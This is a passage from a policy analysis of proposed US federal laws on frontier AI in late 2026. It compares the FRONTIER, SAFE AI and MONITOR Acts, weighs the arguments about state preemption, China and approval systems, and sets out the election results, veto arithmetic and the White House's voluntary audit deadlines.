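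Large companies can also capture a law by weakening it. Anthropic's draft bill would have let evaluators certify themselves, which would suit a large developer better than a strict licensing system. In their September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies therefore ask that the government, "not AI companies", set the safety standards. This remedy deals with capture more directly than having no law, which leaves the companies to write their own rules, though Sacks would presumably dislike it.

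### Whether a law can keep up

Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, wants the industry to work out how to regulate itself first. Congress could then codify some of the results. This would reduce the risk of a law designed for models that are already out of date.

Congress can reduce the same risk by putting the duties in the statute and leaving the technical standards to an agency. The delay before a statute takes effect is a harder problem. Most of the SAFE AI Act, a House proposal from late November, would not take effect until 18 months after enactment. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this delay the bill's biggest problem. If the president signed it in March 2027, most of its duties would begin in September 2028, about four months before the end of Trump's term.

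Executive action isn't reliably faster than legislation. Biden's Commerce Department had almost 15 months to turn its reporting duty into a permanent rule and didn't finish. Congress could also make simpler duties, such as reporting a stolen model, take effect at once, because developers don't need 18 months to prepare for them. The SAFE AI Act already takes this approach with its emergency power to halt a model, which would be available almost immediately.

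### Competition with China

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI companies "can self-police" and that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, also describes AI as an economic and ideological race with China.

Johnson was arguing against a moratorium, which some members do want. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for Congress to "pause advanced AI development NOW" (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). But the FRONTIER Act would not pause anything unless the government found an imminent danger. It would also require large developers to explain how they protect their model weights, the theft of which could end a developer's lead overnight. China also has rules, and since 2023 has required security assessments for many public chatbots, though largely to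 control what they say.

Johnson's argument is much stronger against limits on the pace of development. If a Chinese developer were six months behind, making an American company wait 90 days before using its newest model to build the next one might halve the company's lead. Supporters of such limits can reply that a lead is of little use if the company can't control what it builds. That may be right, but it's a reason to seek an agreement with China alongside a domestic limit, and no act of Congress can guarantee such an agreement.

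### Approval and false confidence

If the government had to approve each model before release, people might trust approved models more than the tests justified. The Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the safety assessment to Boeing. Two crashes then killed 346 people. Tests for AI models are far less mature than tests for aircraft, and a model can become more dangerous after approval when users connect it to new tools.

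This objection applies most directly to the MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, that would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The objection would be even more serious if the regulator lacked expertise. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* says that CAISI, the government's testing office, has been sidelined, has recently lost important staff, and is unlikely to function well in the near future.

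The Federal Aviation Administration wrongly certified the 737 MAX, but it could also ground the plane, and did so in March 2019. An AI approval system is safer if the regulator keeps watching approved models and can withdraw approval quickly. The regulator should also publish what it tested and what it could not test. False confidence would still be a danger without an approval system, because a developer could advertise a favorable report from a lenient auditor.

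### Advocates who oppose a weak statute

Some strong supporters of a federal law have opposed particular bills. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but said it "should not be passed" in that form. It wanted narrower limits on state law and somewhat stronger federal powers. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

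The July bill did not fully satisfy these critics. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation called it an improvement but objected to its treatment of state laws and its lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. Congress seems unusually open to AI legislation at the moment, and Hashim's broader worry about Anthropic's draft was that a weak law would use up the opportunity to pass a stronger one.

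In November, Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said it was "absolutely indefensible" to put the subject off until next year because the risks were imminent. But he wants binding standards, so his call for speed is not an argument for accepting whatever bill can pass.

The states' experience suggests that a modest first law can lead to a stronger one. California passed SB 53 without requiring audits, and Illinois copied most of it the next year and added an audit requirement. But Illinois could do that because California's law didn't bind it. If Congress passed a weak law and barred the states from going further, only Congress could strengthen it. The advocates are right to reject a weak law that overrides stronger state laws. They have much less reason to reject a modest law that lets states go further, since the main drawback would be some lost political momentum.

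### The bills in early December 2026

The original FRONTIER Act was still before two committees of the U.S. House of Representatives in September. Representative Lori Trahan has since released a revised version. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her, is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and followed it with a discussion draft. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, and Maloy says it would leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

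None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who tests the models and what standard applies.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who evaluates models | Main requirement |
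|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Jacobs, Beyer (D); Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Independent verification organizations | The government must approve a model before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (D) | Independent verification organizations | Outside evaluation, without binding federal safety standards |

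The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, as well as before release. CAISI could limit how quickly a company's models gain new abilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. It is also the only one with a Republican sponsor, but the support of one Republican leaves it far short of a majority in the current House.

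On September 29, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have given the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz objected because he thought the bill gave the board and Commerce too much authority, and he preferred a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). His concern about unchecked officials is reasonable after the government's treatment of Anthropic, but Congress could address it by requiring prompt court review of orders against a model while keeping the board's power to set standards.

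Cruz said he was still working on a bill about catastrophic AI risks with Majority Leader John Thune and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Two weeks earlier, when the senators had not released a text, Thune had said he would see "if it gets any traction". Cruz also wants a federal law to deal with what he calls a patchwork of state laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, opposes overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.

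Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill was certainly impossible before the November election and probably impossible in the session after it. His own bill would require a shutdown switch controlled by the companies, and he wasn't sure whether anyone would object to it.

A federal statute could also pass as part of the annual defense authorization bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members often attach measures that would struggle to pass alone. The 2018 export control statute became law that way. In December 2020 Trump vetoed a defense bill that contained a law on federal AI research, and Congress overrode him by 322-87 in the House and 81-13 in the Senate.

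A complete system of AI regulation would be hard to attach to the annual defense bill this December, because the House sponsors of the SAFE AI Act are still collecting comments on it. A short provision making CAISI permanent by law would be easier, since the House Science Committee has already approved one. In 2027, the defense bill may be more useful to supporters of a strong statute, because a president who wanted to stop the AI provisions would have to veto the whole bill.

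### The election and a possible veto

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale dated November 17, counts 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, with ten not yet assigned, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with one not yet assigned. Republicans keep control until the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then expires, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

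Democrats will chair the committees in the new Congress and decide which bills get a vote. That should help Trahan. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, has cited her work as an example of what the party is doing on AI. A bill could pass the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate, 55 Democrats would still need five Republicans to end debate, which takes 60 votes.

Overriding a veto would be much harder. If every member voted, it would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. By WilmerHale's count, the Democrats would need 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators. Even if they won every remaining seat, they would still need 24 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. At least five House Republicans have sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act or the SAFE AI Act proposal, so there is some Republican support in the House, but not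 nearly enough for an override.

Trump might not veto every bill. He called the warnings about AI a "hoax" in September, but two weeks later he signed the White House Accord, which says that turning its steps into law may eventually make sense. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto should push Congress toward light regulation that addresses the main concerns. Trump does seem more likely to sign a bill of that kind. Rules requiring incident reports, published safety frameworks and outside audits would be easier for him to accept than limits on the pace of development, because the leading companies have already endorsed much of what those rules would require.

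The likely obstacle to agreement is whether a federal statute should override state AI laws. Trump has tried to override them, and House Democrats have just dropped such a provision from their main bill. A compromise might have to omit the issue, which would leave existing state laws in place.

### What the companies and the public want

On November 30, the leaders of three major AI developers called for limits on their own technology. Amodei wanted Congress to require the steps in his plan and let the government stop companies from training or releasing dangerous models. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". His argument is very close to the one Schumer made in 2023, and his company has tried most of the alternatives to legislation.

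Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI asked for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. In VandeHei and Allen's account, only Amodei proposes an American statute.

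Elsewhere, OpenAI has asked for legislation. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's June blueprint proposed "reverse federalism", its term for building a national framework from recent and pending state laws. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, the company says that democratic governments, "not solely" the labs, should make critical decisions about frontier safety. Until Congress acts, it wants states to pass matching laws.

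AI companies' requests for regulation are probably sincere, at least in part, because a company that wants to slow down has an interest in binding its competitors. But a company risks little by calling for regulation in general terms. Its lobbyists' positions on penalties, licensing and the power to stop a model are better evidence of what it would accept. Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than its public statements suggested.

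Public opinion favors safety rules, though few polls cover a specific bill. In a Gallup survey from April and May 2025, 80% of Americans preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The question is useful because it presents a tradeoff, but it combines safety with data security, so some people may have chosen the rules mainly because they care about privacy. A more recent poll by the newsletter Transformer found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown.

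The election is weaker evidence of support for a frontier safety law, because new members of Congress could keep their campaign promises on AI without voting on catastrophic risk. WilmerHale says that AI became a prominent issue, but the concerns it lists are lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

### What executive action can do in the meantime

On December 3, the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the White House Accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that standards for their internal controls and reviews by their boards are due in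 January.

The deadlines give the accord a timeline, which it originally lacked, but it is still not binding. Four weeks is very little time to find an independent auditor who understands frontier models. Even so, Congress could learn from the audits what an audit costs, what access auditors need and which problems they can find. The administration should publish the standards and ask the companies to share the audit reports with Congress.

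Voluntary cooperation could also address the pace of development. The lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws have asked the leading companies for an independently verified agreement to pace their work until safety research catches up, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Scott Wiener's office. They evidently still see a need for voluntary commitments alongside their own statutes. The president could reduce the agreement's antitrust risk by approving it under the Defense Production Act.

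WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that the commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. This advice should discourage false promises, but it may also make companies more reluctant to promise anything ambitious.

These steps may or may not make a later law more likely, and the accord has already provided evidence on both sides. On the day the companies signed it, Johnson praised their "statement of principles" without committing to any legislation, and Cruz blocked Warner's bill. Cruz gave other reasons, but an agreement that appears to solve the problem makes it easier for Congress to do nothing.

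Lawmakers often prefer to codify what companies already do. CSIS found that the most demanding state AI bills had stalled, while modest ones that followed industry practice had become law. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants a statute partly because the administration already tests models informally and he would like "a little more process around it". Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act's approval system as in effect a formal version of what the administration does now.

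Executive action probably improves the chances of a modest law, because it makes audits and testing look normal. It may do little for a strong one, since companies will not volunteer for strict limits they expect to lose money on. A law's chances also depend heavily on whether Congress can see the audit results. From January, Democratic committee chairs can subpoena the reports if companies refuse to share them, and the president cannot veto a subpoena.
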